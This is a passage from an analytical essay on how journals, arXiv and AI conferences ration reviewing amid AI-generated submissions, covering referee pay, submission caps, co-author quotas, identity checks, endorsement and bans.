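The difference at *Biology Open* was much larger, but the journal did not assign papers to the two groups at random. Gorelick (2026), its editor, explains in *Biology Open 2025* that papers went to unpaid referees if the journal had no contracted expert on the subject or if a sister journal had already reviewed and rejected them. Money probably accounts for only part of the difference, since offering referees $250 saved only one day at *Critical Care Medicine*. Recruiting willing referees beforehand and holding them to a deadline may matter more. Paid referees don't seem to have been more lenient, since *Biology Open* accepted 59% of the papers they reviewed and 61% of the others.

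If each paper gets two reports at £220, *Biology Open* spends about £750 on referees for every paper it accepts. Gorelick and a co-author concede that nobody has tested whether paying referees is affordable on a large scale, and *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) expresses the same doubt. Jonas Kunst, who founded a publisher that pays referees and editors, called it an "uphill battle" in Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (2026).

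Payment per report also rewards referees who let a model do the work. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) studies referees who can use AI tools to produce a plausible report without evaluating the paper, and finds that the best direction for editorial reform reverses once such tools are common. *Biology Open* and *ReviewCoin* both make payment depend on someone approving the report. An editor can see immediately that a report is late, but may have to read the paper to tell whether a polished report actually evaluates it.

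Some journals reward referees with something other than cash. *Open Biology* gives them tokens that reduce its article processing charge (Pines, 2025, *Reviewers in 2024*). *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026) describes Quorum, a free information technology journal where one review earns the right to submit one paper. In simulations, the journal had to hand out credits to get started, and unused credits piled up as it grew. This would be expected if each paper needs two reviews, because it then creates two credits and uses one. Reviews bring a journal's owner no money, so a sham journal would have little to gain from copying Quorum.

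### Charging for machine help

A journal might also charge more for papers written with AI. *AI and Publication Commons* (Atasu, 2026) models a leading journal whose referees make more mistakes as AI-assisted submissions increase. In the model, if the journal can observe who used AI, it can reach the best possible outcome by combining a submission fee, a fee that depends on AI use, and pay for referees. The fees discourage excess submissions, and the pay encourages more careful reviewing.

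Real journals can detect only some uses of AI, because detectors analyze only the prose. If a journal relied on authors to declare their use of AI, those who admitted it would pay more than those who hid it.

For journals that can't observe whether authors used AI, Atasu proposes letting authors choose between a main track and one with AI-assisted review. In the model, those who used AI choose the AI-assisted track. Its reviews may be less accurate, which helps weak papers, but acceptance there is worth less, which keeps strong papers on the main track. Suppose acceptance is worth $5,000 on the main track and $3,000 on the AI-assisted track. If a machine-written paper has a 10% chance with the main track's careful referees and a 25% chance on the AI-assisted track, its author expects $500 from the main track and $750 from the AI-assisted one, and chooses the latter. An author with a 60% chance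 on the main track and a 50% chance on the AI-assisted track expects $3,000 and $1,500, and chooses the main track.

In this example, authors sort themselves by their odds, whether or not they used AI. They would also send a weak paper written without AI to the AI-assisted track, but not a strong one written with it. That might suit the journal just as well. In Atasu's model, two tracks recover much of the impact the journal loses to the flood, though apparently not all of it. A publisher that earned an APC on each acceptance would have a reason to let the less accurate track grow.

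Achim finds a more general advantage in making authors pay for the reviewing they use. In a competitive market where they do, making research cheaper to produce increases total benefit after costs, whereas under ordinary peer review it can reduce the amount of verified knowledge. Achim assumes that authors get the reviewing they pay for, which somebody would have to check.

### What an outsider can check

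Journals can publish their acceptance rates and turnaround times. *Biology Open* releases detailed figures every year, and in January 2025 it introduced transparent peer review, which lets readers see the referees' reports. A sham journal could copy all of this at little cost by inventing the figures and having a model write the reports. Even a true acceptance rate can mislead, because a journal that rejects papers unread looks highly selective.

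Confirmation from the referees that they wrote their reports is harder to fake. An auditor could pick ten reports and write to the referees at the addresses on their universities' websites. If half of the journal's reports were fake, the chance of missing them all would be about one in 1,000. If only one in 20 were fake, that chance would be 60%, so the auditor would need a larger sample. The journal would have to give the auditor names it normally keeps secret, and a referee who had let a model write the report could still claim to have written it.

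Test submissions avoid that problem, but the right test depends on what the journal is paid to do. John Bohannon's fake cancer paper exposed journals that were paid to accept papers. A journal that profits from rejecting papers unread would have rejected his and passed the test. To catch it, someone would have to submit good unpublished papers, which would tie them up for months and also take up referees' time at honest journals.

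A cap on fee income reduces the reward for attracting hopeless papers. In the earlier example, a sham journal that charged on entry and drew 4,000 extra papers took $1 million. A cap would cut that to $200,000, but the owner would still collect this money without reading any papers. The cap would work better if it rose with the number of reports that an auditor had confirmed. An owner could announce a cap and then ignore it, so somebody with access to the accounts has to enforce it.

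Waivers help authors who can't pay, but they are weak evidence that a journal is honest. A sham journal can advertise them for free and then refuse requests. If it does grant one, it gives up the same $200 as an honest journal would, but avoids the cost of a review.

A sham journal can also invent its auditor, much as OMICS's journals took their impact factors from a dubious agency. Anybody can copy a badge, so authors should start from the auditor's own website and look for the journal there. An auditor paid by the journals it inspects has a reason to keep them happy, so it would be safer for a funder or a group of universities to pay it.

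## Can a limit per author replace a price?

A journal can also ration its referees' time without charging anybody, by using a submission cap to limit how many items each person may submit in a given period. The cap brings in no money, so it gives the journal's owner no new reason to solicit hopeless papers, accept bad ones or reject good ones. A journal funded by article processing charges (APCs) still earns more by accepting more, but the cap limits how many papers each author can pay to publish. A sham journal could announce a cap and ignore it, but the cap would give it no fee or deposit to steal. The drawback is that a cap doesn't pay for reviewing.

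An author who has ten finished papers and may submit two has to leave eight out. Each mediocre paper the author sends takes the place of a better one, so the author does some of the editor's sorting. Lawford puts numbers on this. Suppose each paper has a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A paper picked at random is worth 0.5 on average. If an author has $M$ papers and submits the best $K$, their average value is

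$$1 - \frac{K+1}{2(M+1)}$$

The best two of ten papers average 0.86. If a language model helps the author produce 20 papers, the best two average 0.93. Without a cap, the author might submit all 20, and the average would be 0.5. Under a cap, a language model lets authors choose from more papers without adding to the journal's reading load.

But authors rarely have all their papers ready at once. An author choosing what to submit in February doesn't know what they will have finished by November, and Lawford accepts that this may reduce the gains. A cap also selects only within each author's own work, so a person with ten worthless papers still sends two.

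### The caps of 2026

The preprint server arXiv introduced the broadest cap on 1 October 2026, limiting each person to two submissions per calendar month across all fields. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that moderators used to hold back anyone who submitted far more than a person could write, but AI has made this limit hard to identify. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

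*Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) reports that about 300 volunteers moderate arXiv, which works out at 135 papers each that month. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and delay everyone else's by days or weeks. A limit per author suits that problem well.

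Several journals have set tighter limits. The *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART) received 45 to 50 submissions a month in autumn 2023 and 119 in April 2026. Its editors want authors to check their own work instead of leaving that to referees (JPART, 2026). The *American Journal of Political Science*'s *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) reports that submissions grew 19% in a year and that one scholar sent six manuscripts in four months. Submissions to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a free online journal, tripled in a year. Its cap depends on the number of co-authors (TMLR, *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*).

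Large AI conferences limit newcomers strictly and established authors much more loosely. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) allows each author 20 papers in 2027, but only one of them can be a paper on which no author is qualified to review. The computer vision conference CVPR has a similar pair of rules in its *2027 Author Guidelines*. The philosophy journal *Mind* allows only one article per author a year, according to Leiter Reports' *Limits on article submissions during a specified time period?* (2026). The rule at *The Accounting Review* comes from Lawford.

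| Gatekeeper | Limit | Whose allowance a paper uses up |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 a month | The person who submits it |
| TMLR | 2 a year for papers written alone, rising to 9 for papers by nine people | Every author's |
| JPART, in full from January 2027 | 3 a year, or 2 if editors desk-reject both | Every author's |
| *American Journal of Political Science* | 3 in any 12 months, plus 1 on request | Every author's |
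| *The Accounting Review* | 8 first-round submissions in any 24 months | Each individual author's |
| ICLR 2027 | 20, including at most 1 with no qualified reviewer | Every author's |
| CVPR 2027 | 25, including at most 1 with no qualified reviewer | Every author's |
| *Mind* | 1 in any 12 months | The corresponding author's |

The first figure from a conference that caps submissions per author is discouraging. The computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) posted in October that ICLR 2027 had received 60,000 submissions, along with another researcher's claim that this was more than in all previous years combined. The number is unofficial, and the total might have been higher without the caps. Hiemstra suggested that conferences should invite their speakers instead.

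The caps could not do much, judging by ICLR's own figures. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before. About 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review, and about 40% of those came from people who had sent several such papers. The stricter limit would therefore have affected at most about 8% of all submissions, and fewer in practice because each author could still send one. Neither limit restricts how many new people can send one paper each.

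ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) describes the same problem at the service that reviews papers for the main conferences on language processing. In May it had 17,087 submissions and 10,636 reviewers, or 1.6 papers per reviewer, up from 1.2 in January. The service has since decided to cap total submissions. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) requires authors to provide a qualified reviewer or chair with each submission from October, and submissions without one enter a lottery for the remaining capacity. This protects reviewers however many authors submit. But 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no publication record the service could find, and many of those authors will now depend on the lottery.

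### When a cap beats a fee

Lawford compares a cap with the fee that would bring in the same number of papers. The fee does better if it deters all authors equally. In the ten-paper example, authors would submit only papers worth more than 0.8, and these would average 0.9, compared with 0.86 under the cap. An author with four such papers could submit all four and an author with none would submit none, whereas the cap gives each of them two places.

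The fee loses this advantage if it deters some authors more than others. Let $d_i$ be the cut-off above which author $i$ submits a paper, measured relative to that author's own range of work. The cap gives an average value at least as high as the fee when

$$\sigma_d^2 + 2\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{K(M-K)}{M^2(M+1)}$$

Here $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the cut-offs across authors, and $\gamma$ is the covariance between an author's cut-off and the general quality of that author's work. With ten papers and two places, the right-hand side is about 0.015.

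In the simplest case, all authors are equally good and differ only in how strongly they feel the fee. The cap then yields better papers on average than the fee once the standard deviation of that sensitivity exceeds about 15% of its mean. Suppose half the authors feel the fee 15% more than average and half feel it 15% less. The first group submits only papers worth more than 0.92, an average of 0.8 papers per author. The second group submits papers worth more than 0.68, an average of 3.2 per author. The average worth of all these papers is 0.86, the same as under the cap. If the two groups differ from the average by 20% instead, the average worth under the fee falls to 0.84.

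Nobody seems to have measured how much authors really differ, but 15% is a low bar, given how unequal their research budgets are.

The covariance term can reverse this result. Suppose everyone feels the fee equally, but half the authors write papers that are each worth 0.3 more than the other half's. Under the fee, the stronger authors submit 3.5 papers each and the weaker ones 0.5, and the average value is 1.11, compared with 1.01 under the cap. A cap gives weak authors as much of the referees' time as it gives strong ones. It works best where authors differ more in money than in ability, and most journals' authors differ in both. Lawford sees some merit in using a cap to stop extreme volume and a fee to discourage weak papers. *California Management Review* now uses both.

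### Do authors know which of their papers are best?

All of this assumes authors can rank their own papers. If they chose papers to submit at random, a cap would still reduce the number of submissions, but the average would fall back to 0.5.

Authors greatly overrate their papers' chances of acceptance, as Rastogi and colleagues found in the conference survey mentioned earlier, but this matters less under a cap than under a fee. An author who believes three papers have chances of 80%, 70% and 60%, when the true chances are 35%, 25% and 15%, will pay to submit papers that aren't worth the fee. Under a cap of two, the same author still submits the two papers with the best chances, because the overestimates don't change their order.

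Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, tested the ordering directly. Just after the deadline for ICML 2023, a large machine learning conference, they asked authors with several submissions to rank them, and 1,342 did. They counted citations over 16 months for the 1,527 papers they could match. The papers that authors ranked first averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author. The table compares each author's top and bottom papers, first by the author's own ranking and then by the referees' final scores.

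| Average citations | Author's top paper | Author's bottom paper | Referees' top paper | Referees' bottom paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than referees do. For accepted papers, much of the difference comes from one article with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but the referees scored below the same authors' other submissions. The comparison covers 280 authors, so if the article counts once, leaving it out would reduce the citation gap between higher- and lower-ranked papers to about 10 under the authors' rankings and raise it to about 11 under the referees' scores. For rejected papers, the authors did much better than the referees, and that result doesn't depend on the article.

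The rankings may have been partly self-fulfilling, because authors promote their favourite papers. Su and colleagues allowed for self-citation and early posting online, but some talks and recommendations leave no record. Authors were also ranking papers they had already chosen to submit, and no places depended on the rankings. Under a cap, they would favour the papers most likely to be accepted, which may be safe papers rather than the most important ones.

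Most of these authors presumably knew their papers well, but that is no longer a safe assumption. According to TMLR, in 2026 one of its editors-in-chief invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were heading for desk rejection. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. These submissions were among the journal's worst, so their authors don't represent TMLR authors in general, but people who don't understand their own papers can hardly rank them. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that some authors will have to pass an interview from January 2027.

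### Counting co-authors

A cap must specify which authors a joint paper counts against. ArXiv counts it only against the person who submits it. Rejected papers count towards that person's limit, but papers submitted by a co-author do not, according to a summary of the rules by theHigherGeometer (2026). The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to submit. Five people who always write together could submit ten papers a month.

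Most of the journals and conferences count each paper in full against every author's limit, which closes that gap but hurts junior researchers. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025) gives the example of a student whose only paper is co-written with a professor who is over the limit. If the conference rejects that paper, the professor has plenty of others, but the student may have needed it for a thesis or a job application. The study shows that no method of choosing which papers to reject can always avoid punishing people for their co-authors' extra submissions.

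A conference that limits papers per author can still reduce rejections by choosing more carefully which papers to reject. Suppose two professors are each one paper over the limit. Rejecting a paper they wrote together brings both within the limit, while rejecting a separate paper from each loses two. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) tested a method for finding such overlaps on 11 years of ICLR submissions, and avoided up to 19% of the rejections.

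Another approach is to charge each author less when a paper has more authors. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, considers dividing the charge equally, so that a paper by two people costs each of them half a place. But an author with two places could then add one spurious name to every paper and submit four instead of two. Shah prefers a harmonic quota, under which a paper with $a$ authors costs each of them

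$$f(a) = \frac{1}{H_a}, \qquad H_a = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1a$$

This matches a model of credit, supported by surveys, in which the first of $a$ authors gets a share $1/H_a$ of the credit for a paper. An author with two places who works alone gets two units of credit for two papers. With one spurious co-author, each paper uses two-thirds of a place, so the author can submit three papers but gets only two-thirds of the credit for each, which still totals two. Shah also lets organisers add a fixed amount to the share of a place that each paper uses, so that nobody can exceed a chosen ceiling however many names they add.

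TMLR, where Shah is an editor-in-chief, uses a more generous version. The table shows how many papers an author with two places could submit under each rule if every paper had the same number of authors.

| Rule | 1 author | 2 authors | 3 authors | 5 authors | 9 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full charge to everyone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmonic | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| TMLR's version | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
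| Equal split | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 18 |

Shah acknowledges that rules more generous than the harmonic one can reward padding the author list. At TMLR, a lone author who added eight names to every paper could submit nine papers and collect 3.2 units of credit instead of two. But each of the other eight would use up a whole year's allowance, so they would have to be people who never meant to submit anything. TMLR also doubles the allowance of authors who review or edit for it.

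### Getting round a cap

A limit per author makes names valuable, because each one carries an allowance. ICLR admits that its limit on newcomers gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell "gift authorships" on papers they did not work on. One reviewer could do this for up to 20 papers. The organisers are watching for these arrangements and ask people to report them, but it is hard to tell a gift authorship from light supervision by a senior colleague.

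A simpler way around a cap is to open a second account. The *American Journal of Political Science* forbids this, and TMLR threatens offenders with a lifetime ban. These rules should deter researchers with careers to protect, but they won't deter paper mills, which have plenty of names to use. A cap therefore works only as well as the gatekeeper's checks on authors' identities.

Authors can also comply with a cap by spreading their papers across journals. Someone with ten papers can send two to each of five journals that cap submissions at two, and referees still have to deal with all ten. The *American Journal of Political Science* says it hopes authors will send it only their most suitable papers and find other journals for the rest. This sorting is useful if the other journals have referees to spare, but the smallest journals may already be the most overwhelmed.

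The journal argues that its cap will do authors very little harm, because it knows of nobody in recent years who published more than three articles there in 12 months. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because a cap on submissions can also hurt authors who never come near three publications. An author who submits six papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, can expect 0.6 acceptances. If the same author can submit only three and doesn't know which are best, that falls to 0.3. The cap is nearly harmless only for authors who can rank their papers well.

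ICLR is more open about the drawbacks. It expects to constrain established researchers from other fields, whose publications don't qualify them as reviewers, and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that earlier referees treated badly. Newcomers' papers that reached full review the year before were accepted at about half the usual rate, but ICLR says many of those papers were excellent.

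### Denominator gaming

Some people might submit junk without wanting anyone to accept it. If a conference always accepts the same share of its submissions, every worthless paper makes room for a better one. Shan and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect denominator gaming. Let $\alpha$ be the conference's fixed acceptance rate, $N_h$ the number of genuine papers and $N_a$ the number of worthless ones. If referees reject all the worthless papers, a genuine paper's chance of acceptance becomes

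$$\hat\alpha = \alpha\left(1 + \frac{N_a}{N_h}\right)$$

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 genuine papers and accepts 25%, or 250. If somebody submits another 200 worthless papers and the acceptance rate stays at 25%, the conference accepts 300. If it rejects all the worthless ones, a genuine paper's chance rises to 30%, and the extra 50 accepted are papers it would otherwise have rejected.

Shan and colleagues present this as a potential threat, and it would be a poor investment for most people. A group with ten genuine papers would expect 3 acceptances instead of 2.5. At $15 each, the 200 worthless papers would cost $3,000, and rivals would get nearly all the benefit. The group would gain more if its own papers fell just below the old cut-off. A $100 submission fee would add $20,000 to the cost. Under ICLR's limits, the group would need the names of 200 newcomers or at least ten established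 researchers.

Even without a plot, a flood of weak papers also lowers the standard at a conference that keeps to its usual acceptance rate. Between 2021 and 2025, acceptance rates at NeurIPS averaged 25.5%, with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point. Rates at some other conferences varied more, and a steady rate doesn't prove that organisers aim for one. ICLR's rate averaged 31%. If ICLR does receive 60,000 submissions and keeps to that rate, it will accept about 18,700 papers.

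A gatekeeper can remove the reward by accepting a fixed number of papers or, like TMLR, any paper that meets a stated standard. If the conference in the example had exactly 250 places, the 200 worthless papers would not improve anyone's chances, though referees would still have to read them.

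## Can whitelists and reputation work without shutting out newcomers?

Submission caps and plans to treat trusted authors differently from strangers work only if the gatekeeper knows who is submitting. A gatekeeper can check that a submitter is a real person, ask somebody it knows to vouch for them, keep a record of their conduct, or accept work only from people it has invited. An invitation list is the strictest kind of whitelist (a list of people or outlets approved in advance). These methods check different things. A passport doesn't show that its owner can do research, and a good researcher may not know anyone who can vouch for them.

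| Tool | What it shows | What it needs in order to work | Whom it can shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | A real person stands behind the name | Documents or accounts that are hard to duplicate | People with no institution, or in countries the service doesn't cover |
| Vouching | Someone known thinks the submitter belongs | Vouchers with something to lose | People with no contacts in the field |
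| Record of conduct | How the submitter behaved before | Names that are costly to replace | Beginners, who have no record |
| Invitation only | The gatekeeper already wants this person's work | Some way of finding new people | Everyone else |

### Why free names make newcomers suspect

A record of conduct seems the fairest of the four, because it judges people by what they have done. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, explain why such a record can't work alone on the internet. In their model, people are paired at random each round, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everybody can look up what each name has done.

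When names are permanent, people can treat newcomers well and punish only those who cheated in the previous round. That stops working when people can change names freely, because someone who cheats and takes a new name every round gets 2 points a round, while an honest player gets 1.

One answer is to make newcomers accept worse treatment at first. Suppose players in a repeated game each score 1 per round when they cooperate, but established players cheat every newcomer, who has to put up with it. A player who cheats now gains 1 extra point, but comes back under a new name and scores −1 in the next round instead of 1, a loss of 2. A loss of 1 would be enough to deter cheating, so established players need to cheat only about half the newcomers they meet. A genuine newcomer still loses 1 point on average without having done anything wrong. Established players gain half of that, and the other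 half is wasted. If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, the average score falls from 1 to about 0.95.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. Trusting newcomers until somebody cheats wouldn't work for long, because somebody will make a mistake in almost every round.

The same basic condition applies to editors and authors, although they don't trade places as the players in this game do. A ban deters people only if starting again under a new name costs them more than they gained by misbehaving. The poor writer in the first section expected to make 50 cents on each machine-written story. If a new name costs $5, the magazine has to ban the sender within about ten stories to wipe out the profit, but no ban is fast enough to do that if a new name is free.

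Gatekeepers could charge for each new name and then trust newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick find that differences in wealth make this difficult. In one of their examples, people stay for ten rounds on average, and a rich player minds paying only a hundredth as much as a poor one. A rich player gains one point by cheating, so a fee large enough to outweigh that gain is worth at least 100 points to a poor player. The poor player expects to gain only about ten points from taking part, and so stays away.

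They prefer free pseudonyms that people can't swap for new ones. A trusted intermediary would issue each person one permanent pseudonym per community, and encryption could keep even the intermediary from knowing which pseudonym belonged to whom. Pseudonyms would be voluntary, but honest people would want to use them because others would distrust anyone who didn't. Ford and Strauss (2008) likewise blame disposable identities rather than anonymity, and suggest handing out pseudonyms at gatherings, one to each person who attends. A conference could do that easily, but only for people who can afford the trip.

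### Checking who people are

Journals are far from ensuring that each person submits under only one name. Most of their submission systems still accept a personal email address as proof of identity, according to *Moving From Identifier to Identity for Researchers* (Lloyd, 2026). Some check that the user controls the address, but that doesn't show who the user is. Publishers often check readers more carefully than they check authors, because they lose money when readers get in without paying.

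In March 2025 STM, the publishers' trade association, released a draft framework for checking researchers' identities. STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* recommends that journals match their checks to the risk of fraud and use existing systems such as university logins and ORCID, a free registry that gives each researcher a permanent number. Researchers who can't use one method should be offered another. The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025) adds that the checks would cover referees and editors as well as authors. But Northover's *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* makes clear that publishers can ignore these recommendations, and a year later Lloyd, a member of the STM group, wrote that relatively little had changed.

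SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, requires submitters to link an ORCID account. It also paused most new papers about AI for 90 days, mainly so that moderators could reject them faster. Papers that a peer-reviewed journal had already accepted were exempt. There seem to be no public figures on the effect of either measure. Anyone with an email address can open an ORCID account, so an account by itself proves little. It is stronger evidence once a university has confirmed on the ORCID record that the person works there.

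Lloyd, who runs a company that sells identity services, argues that even small extra costs could make paper mills unprofitable, because they depend on creating identities cheaply. The argument is plausible for invented referees and guest editors, like those who approved the mills' papers at Hindawi. It is weaker for authors, because a mill's customers want publications under their own names and many can show a passport and a university address.

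Honest outsiders can look like fakes. Retraction Watch's *Can a better ID system for authors, reviewers and editors reduce fraud* lists clues that journals use to spot invented people, including no professional affiliation, no ORCID profile and strings of random numbers in the email address. Lloyd adds a publication history that is empty or impossibly long. An independent researcher with a first paper could fit most of these clues. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitters are invented, and 90% of the invented submitters and 10% of the real ones have no affiliation. A journal that stopped everyone without an affiliation would catch 45 fakes and 95 real people.

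In February 2023, Neil Clarke of the magazine *Clarkesworld* looked at identity services and found that they were too expensive and didn't cover some regions. Using them would be "the same as banning entire countries", he wrote in a thread preserved as AI Incident Database's *Tweet* (2023). He had also noticed regional patterns in the junk submissions, but warned that acting on them could "paint legitimate authors with the same brush", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Clarkesworld cancels article submissions after an increase in AI-written stories*.

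That caution was practical as well as fair, because a filter built on the early pattern would have blocked the wrong countries once the United States became the main source of suspicious stories. *Clarkesworld* received stories from 133 countries in 2025, and almost 40% of its submissions came from outside the United States.

### Asking someone to vouch

ArXiv runs the best-known vouching system. An email address at a reputable university or research institute used to be enough for a first submission, but Jones (2026) reports that since 21 January 2026 first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Some people are still endorsed automatically, including, in mathematics, anyone who has an institutional address and has claimed a paper that a co-author submitted (*Math Endorsement*). A doctoral student who has published with a supervisor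 may therefore not need to ask anyone for an endorsement.

arXiv endorsers are supposed to know the author or see the paper, but they don't referee it. They should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field or if the work has no connection with current research. Endorsers must have written a certain number of arXiv papers, counting only those posted between three months and five years ago. The three-month delay also prevents new authors from immediately endorsing their friends.

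The new rule did not stop the flood, and by October arXiv had to add its monthly limit. Without endorsement, submissions might have grown even faster. But endorsement doesn't restrict people who can already post, and they may include many of the heavy submitters the limit targets.

ArXiv's endorsement requirement does keep out some people who may have something to contribute. *Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, argues that the requirement falls unequally on first-time submitters. The researcher raised this with arXiv in January 2026, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and by the letter's account was told "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives one side of a dispute, and the quality of the paper is a separate matter. ArXiv advises outsiders to find someone who has written related papers and email that person, rather than emailing many people at once.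 But the recipient can no longer learn much from a stranger's polite email and fluent draft.

Some endorsers do their own screening. Monperrus, who endorses strangers on published conditions, asks for the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review before deciding. This is better than ignoring a stranger's email, but it replaces personal knowledge of the author with a software check that arXiv could run itself.

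I think the harder problem is what an endorser stands to lose. 

ArXiv can suspend people's right to endorse, but an honest endorser would hardly miss it, because it is mostly a chance to do favours. Suppose arXiv also took away endorsers' own right to post, worth perhaps $5,000 to them, whenever someone they had endorsed sent junk. Selling endorsements to junk senders for $100 each would then be foolish. But if one honest-looking stranger in 50 sent junk, endorsing a stranger would cost an honest endorser $100 on average, for no reward. Most would sensibly endorse only their own students. Heavier penalties make endorsements more reliable, but also harder to get for people without contacts.

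Authors who don't write in English face a further hurdle at arXiv, which now requires an English version of their papers. Physics Today reports that non-English papers make up about 1% of submissions and mentions one in French from 2005 with 1,212 citations.

### Bans and flags

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a model's output without checking it, if the evidence is "incontrovertible". 404 Media quotes examples from arXiv's Thomas Dietterich, including invented references and a leftover note to fill in the real numbers from the experiment. According to Analytics Insight, moderators flag a paper, a section chair confirms the evidence, and the author can appeal.

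The condition that follows the ban may matter more than the ban. Dietterich wrote that a reputable peer-reviewed venue would have to accept the author's later papers before arXiv took them. In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026), under which arXiv would require this in a number of cases, depending on the offence, and would typically lift the condition after three such papers. This closely resembles the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, except that it applies only to proven offenders. It works because endorsement makes a new arXiv name hard to get. On a server that admitted anyone with an email address, a banned author could return under a new name the same day.

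ArXiv generally holds every author responsible for a paper, provided they agreed to be on it. Vitomir Kovanovic, writing in ScienceAlert (2026), calls it harsh to ban dozens of people for one colleague's invented reference, and points out that arXiv has no equivalent ban for discredited theories or illogical arguments. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv would not suspend a team of thousands and would leave the main punishment to the collaboration. But on a paper by five or ten people, a student can still lose a year of posting because of a section somebody else wrote.

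The narrow focus on invented references is easier to defend because anyone can confirm that a reference doesn't exist, whereas moderators would argue at length about whether an argument is illogical. But researchers can easily satisfy the rule without doing better research, by having a program check their references before submission. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv might be unable to enforce it at scale.

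*Clarkesworld* has banned thousands of people, but Clarke bans someone only when certain that a story is generated or plagiarised. When 99% sure, Clarke rejects the story and flags the author so that later submissions get a closer look. Where people can easily submit under a new name, a flag has an advantage over a ban because the author sees only an ordinary rejection and has less reason to return under another name.

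This system also does less harm to authors it flags by mistake. When Clarke decides that the software has wrongly set a story aside, the story goes back to the main pile, and some of these stories have been published. The mistake delays the story by anywhere from hours to a couple of weeks. Clarke's data show no sign that such errors have affected the final choices, though they can include only the errors Clarke noticed. Of the systems here, this one has the best record of staying open to unknown writers, and it depends on one editor's willingness to do the extra reading.

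### Publishing the rejects

A gatekeeper could also deter junk by publishing rejected papers with their authors' names, which puts the authors' reputations at risk. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who had taken part in ICLR 2025, a conference that already does this. After the survey had started, they added a question about the trade-off between deterring junk and keeping legitimate papers, which 648 people answered. About 45% preferred to deter junk even if the conference lost some legitimate papers, while 38% preferred to keep the legitimate papers even if more junk came in. Respondents could tick more than one statement, so these groups may overlap.

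Most respondents thought publishing rejects would deter junk. Yet in the full survey of 2,385 people, only 27% wanted conferences to release all rejected manuscripts. The main worry was that referees at the next conference would look up the earlier rejection and mark the paper down. About 28% of authors said they sometimes avoid fully open conferences, and over half of those who explained why gave this reason. Others held back unfinished papers, which spares referees work, although some had wanted the feedback for a junior co-author.

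ICLR publishes the papers it rejects, but this did not prevent the reported surge in submissions for 2027. Public rejection hurts people more when their reputation matters more to them. One bad paper that stays online may do serious harm to a doctoral student applying for jobs, but it does none to someone using an invented name.

### Invitation only

Some gatekeepers have stopped dealing with strangers. Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026) describes how other outlets closed to submissions after *Clarkesworld* did in 2023, and how editors turned towards contacts they already trusted. In open-source software, volunteers called maintainers review code that anyone may send them, but the drawing tool tldraw stopped accepting outside contributions. Sethi (2026), in *Generative AI and the era of increased gatekeeping*, lists this among several such cases and fears that people without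 a known name or someone to vouch for them will count as nobodies, but expects the tightening to be temporary.

Maintainers of open-source software are better placed than editors to vouch for people, because a contributor's earlier code is usually public and can be tested. They can also remove the financial incentive to send junk. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, ended its bug bounty, a cash reward for reporting security flaws, after a flood of machine-written reports. A fiction magazine would have to stop paying its writers to do the same.

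Clarke said in 2023 that it would be easy to change the software to limit *Clarkesworld* to people who had submitted before, but refused because new authors are "an essential part of this ecosystem and our future". A closed list also shrinks over time. If a magazine loses a tenth of its writers each year and admits no new ones, fewer than 60% are left after five years.

### Buying and stealing a good name

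Once a gatekeeper treats trusted people better, their reputations are worth money. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which skilled people sell their names to less skilled ones. A name is still evidence of skill, but weaker evidence than before. Academic publishing has several versions of this trade. The false Springer's offer of co-authorship to Richard Fateman was one, and the gift authorships that ICLR worries about would be another.

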